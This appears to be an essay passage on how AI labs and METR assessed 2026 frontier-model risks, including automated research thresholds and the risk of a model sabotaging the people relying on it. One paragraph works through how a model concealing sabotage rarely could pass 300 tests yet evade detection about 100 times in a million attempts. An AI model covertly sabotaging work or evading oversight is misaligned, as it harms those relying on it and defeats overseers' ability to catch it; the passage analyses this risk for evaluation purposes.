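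Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less sure than before, because models now pass nearly all of its best task-based tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR described as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

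*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October review of another part of the August report, the section on the risk that a model sabotages the work of the people relying on it. The reviewers had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

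That verdict depends on something close to a tail estimate. A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the report lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. A model that could conceal an act of sabotage in one attempt out of 10,000 would almost certainly be caught in every one of 300 tests. If it made a million attempts inside a company, about 100 would go unnoticed, unless the failures led staff to stop it first.

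METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Benchmark scores can show that a model is improving, but not how often it would complete a month-long project.

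In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model probably hadn't met the threshold for automated research, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had earlier concluded from METR's assessment that the threshold "has already been crossed".

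OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The public accounts of these verdicts cite benchmark scores, staff surveys, expert judgment and trends in overall progress. None of these is an estimate of how often an agent succeeds at tasks it nearly always fails. Anthropic's November decision comes closest to using one, because the company acted on a forecast, but it forecast the pace of research rather than a success rate. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check them.

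OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" works like an upper confidence bound without a number. OpenAI could supply the number by publishing its counts of attempts and successes.
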